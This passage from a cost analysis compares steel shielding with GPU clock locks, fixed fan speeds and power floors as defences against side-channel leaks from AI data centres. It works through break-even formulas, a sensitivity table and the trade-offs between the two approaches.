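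Air-cooled servers are a harder case. Locking their fans at full speed can add about 12% to each server's power use, so a full site that had not reserved this extra power could run 11% fewer servers.

Locking the clocks frees more power than the fans use. In the middle case, it lowers each GPU's peak draw by 80 watts, about three times the 26 watts the fans need. The operator therefore has to pay for power capacity for the fans mainly when the clocks are not locked.

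With its Dimmer program, Meta can run the GPUs with less power held in reserve, which raises the cluster's throughput by about 2%, worth $87 million a year here. But Dimmer lowers GPU power when the load gets too high, so malware could use it to send a signal. An operator who wants constant power would also have to do without Dimmer, whether or not the building has a shield.

### The break-even with shielding

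A shield for a new 100-megawatt hall would probably cost $35 million to $100 million. Five separate 30-megawatt buildings, like Meta's, have about 11% more surface per megawatt than one large hall. Shielding all five, 150 megawatts in total, would therefore cost about $60 million to $165 million, with a middle figure of $110 million.

To compare this with a yearly bill, the developer has to spread the price over the building's life and count the interest on the money. If the shield costs *S*, the interest rate is *r*, the building lasts *n* years and upkeep takes a fraction *m* of the price each year, the yearly cost is

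*A* = *S* × [*r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) + *m*].

With interest at 8%, a life of 15 years and upkeep of 0.8%, a $110 million shield costs $13.7 million a year.

The shield replaces the clock lock but not the fixed fans or the power floor, so the break-even depends only on the lock. If the cluster does work worth *V* a year, a lock that loses a fraction *L* of throughput costs *LV*. It costs the same as the shield when

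*L* = *A*/*V* = 13.7/4,332 = 0.32%.

Counting the electricity that a lock saves raises this by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Even in the low case, a 1% loss, the lock costs three times as much as the shield. In the middle case, a 5% loss, it costs 16 times as much. The 5% lock would be cheaper only if the shield cost more than $1.7 billion, which is more than the buildings themselves would cost ($1.5 billion at $10 million a megawatt).

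A developer who chooses the shield still has to pay for the power floor and the fixed fan speeds. Without a clock lock, the floor costs $18 million, so the shield, floor and fans together cost about $33 million a year, compared with $230 million for fixed clocks, fixed fan speeds and a power floor. If the site has no spare power, the capacity needed for the fans could raise the $33 million to about $80 million.

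### What would change the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time from the middle case, except in the last two rows. The break-even is the throughput loss above which the shield is cheaper than the lock.

| Change | Shield, per year | Value of 1% of throughput | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $14 million | $43 million | 0.3% |
| GPU-hour at $2 | $14 million | $13 million | 1.0% |
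| GPU-hour at $10.58 | $14 million | $69 million | 0.2% |
| Site used for 5 years | $28 million | $43 million | 0.7% |
| Site used for 30 years | $11 million | $43 million | 0.2% |
| Cluster never idle | $14 million | $48 million | 0.3% |
| Cluster idle 40% of the time | $14 million | $29 million | 0.5% |
| Shield at $60 million | $7 million | $43 million | 0.2% |
| Shield at $165 million | $21 million | $43 million | 0.5% |
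| Existing building, shield at $300 million | $37 million | $43 million | 0.9% |
| Existing building, cluster stopped for three months | $164 million | $43 million | 3.8% |
| The same, with 5 years of use left | $349 million | $43 million | 8.1% |

For a new building, changing any one assumption doesn't raise the break-even much above 1%. Making all four less favorable to the shield at once (a GPU-hour at $2, five years of use, 40% idle time and a $165 million shield) raises it to 4.9%, still just below the middle case for the lock.

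If installing the shield in an existing building stops the cluster for three months, the lost work would cost nearly $1.1 billion, more than three times the price of the shield itself. With that loss added to the cost of shielding, a lock that slows training by less than 3.8% is cheaper if the cluster has 15 years of use left. If it has five years left, even a lock that slows training by 5% is cheaper.

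A developer can avoid most of this loss by fitting the shield after old GPUs leave the building and before new ones arrive. Some halls would also need a new cooling system, which the $300 million does not include. Meta's buildings, for example, have no chilled water supply and rely on air, which a shielded hall can take in only through very large vents.

A lower GPU price changes the break-even less when the cluster has to stop while the shield is installed. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost of three months of lost work falls to $327 million, but the work lost to a lock is also worth less. The price of the shield stays the same, so the break-even for an existing building with 15 years left rises from 3.8% to about 5.8%.

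### Which signals each approach removes

The break-even compares costs as if the shield and the fixed settings protected equally well. Both protect against radio leaks, but many of the leaks the settings cover are ones a shield can't stop.

| Leak | Three settings | Shield alone |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from changes in the clock | Stopped while the lock holds | Blocked almost completely |
| Radio waves from changes in load | Weaker, but CPUs can still send them | Blocked almost completely |
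| Slow changes in the building's current | Mostly stopped, except from CPUs and restarts | Not blocked |
| Fan noise | Stopped | Mostly not blocked |
| Receiver inside the hall | Gets less to work with | No protection |
| Malware that controls the firmware | Can switch settings off | Cannot affect the shield |

The cheapest combination that covers radio, current and sound at a new site is therefore a shield with fixed fans and a power floor. Adding a clock lock would cost about another $210 million a year in the middle case. It would mainly help against a receiver inside the hall, which most developers could defend against more cheaply by searching staff and equipment at the entrance.

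Energy storage could replace part of the power floor. At the prototype's price of 35 cents a watt, parts for 150 megawatts would cost about $52 million, or just under $8 million a year over ten years at 8% interest. That is less than half the floor's electricity bill, and storage would still be slightly cheaper if assembly and installation doubled the price. Storage would also avoid the risk that the GPUs' power-burning circuits wear out. But this kind of storage smooths changes that last seconds, so the current would still follow changes that last minutes.

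### The case for starting with settings

An operator can lock clocks and fix fan speeds within days, without new equipment, and can undo both just as quickly. On Blackwell GPUs, the power floor also needs no new equipment. Designing, building and testing a shield takes far longer, and the cluster would be exposed in the meantime.

Settings also suit developers who don't own the building. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies renting large clusters for four or five years, often with direct control of the machines. A tenant with that control can change the GPUs' settings but usually can't add steel shielding to the building. Moving to a shielded site may not be possible either. According to SemiAnalysis, by early 2026 customers had booked all the GPU capacity due to open before August or September.

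The operator can also turn the lock on only when it is needed, for example while training on especially secret data. The 5% lock wastes $217 million worth of work if used all year, and the cost falls in proportion if it is used for only part of the year. The lock is cheaper than a new shield if it runs for less than about 6% of the year, or 23 days. Part-time locking works only if the servers hold nothing worth stealing the rest of the time, and passwords and model weights often stay on them between jobs.

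A trial of the lock would also replace the widest range in the estimate, 1 to 14%, with a measurement. The operator could compare step times with and without the lock on the same job. If steps take about 20 seconds and their lengths vary independently by 5%, the operator could measure each average to within about 0.1% by running 2,500 steps, or about 14 hours, in each setting. Slow drifts in temperature or workload would add error, so the operator should alternate between the two settings several times.

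A developer could use the result to decide whether a shield is worth considering. If careful screening and cooling brought the loss below 0.3%, the lock would be cheaper than a shield even for a new building. At a 5% loss, the lock would cost $18 million a month, more than a shield costs in a year.

### The case for starting with a shield

A shield does not slow training, so its cost stays the same if GPU time becomes more expensive, while the cost of a clock lock rises. A shield with a 15-year life would also outlast about three generations of GPUs. An operator who relies on settings instead has to find a safe clock, fan speed and power floor again for each generation, and pay for the lost throughput every year.

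Shielding also keeps working if malware takes over the servers, because steel walls have no software to attack. A shield can develop faults, but inspectors can find them without trusting the computers.

The main drawback of shielding is the need to decide early, because adding a shield to a finished building costs about three times as much as including one during construction, even before counting lost work. A developer who isn't sure whether a site will need shielding could have the builders leave space for it, or shield one of the five buildings and keep the most sensitive work there. Shielding one building would cost about $22 million at the middle price, but a training job that needs all 83,000 GPUs would not fit in it.

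Construction delays could cost more than the shield. If welding and testing delayed the whole site's opening by a week, the developer would lose up to $83 million worth of work. A month's delay would cost up to $361 million and raise the break-even from 0.3% to about 1.3%. The loss would be smaller if the GPUs arrived late anyway or could run elsewhere in the meantime. A developer who orders a shield should therefore plan for it before construction starts, when the steelwork is least likely to delay other work.

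A tenant who signs a long contract before the building goes up may be able to do the same. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies renting large clusters have considerable influence over the clusters' design, including storage and networking. If the landlord charged the tenant for the whole shield over a five-year contract, the break-even slowdown would be 0.7%, well below what is expected from most clock locks. The landlord might share the cost, since it would keep the shielded building afterwards.
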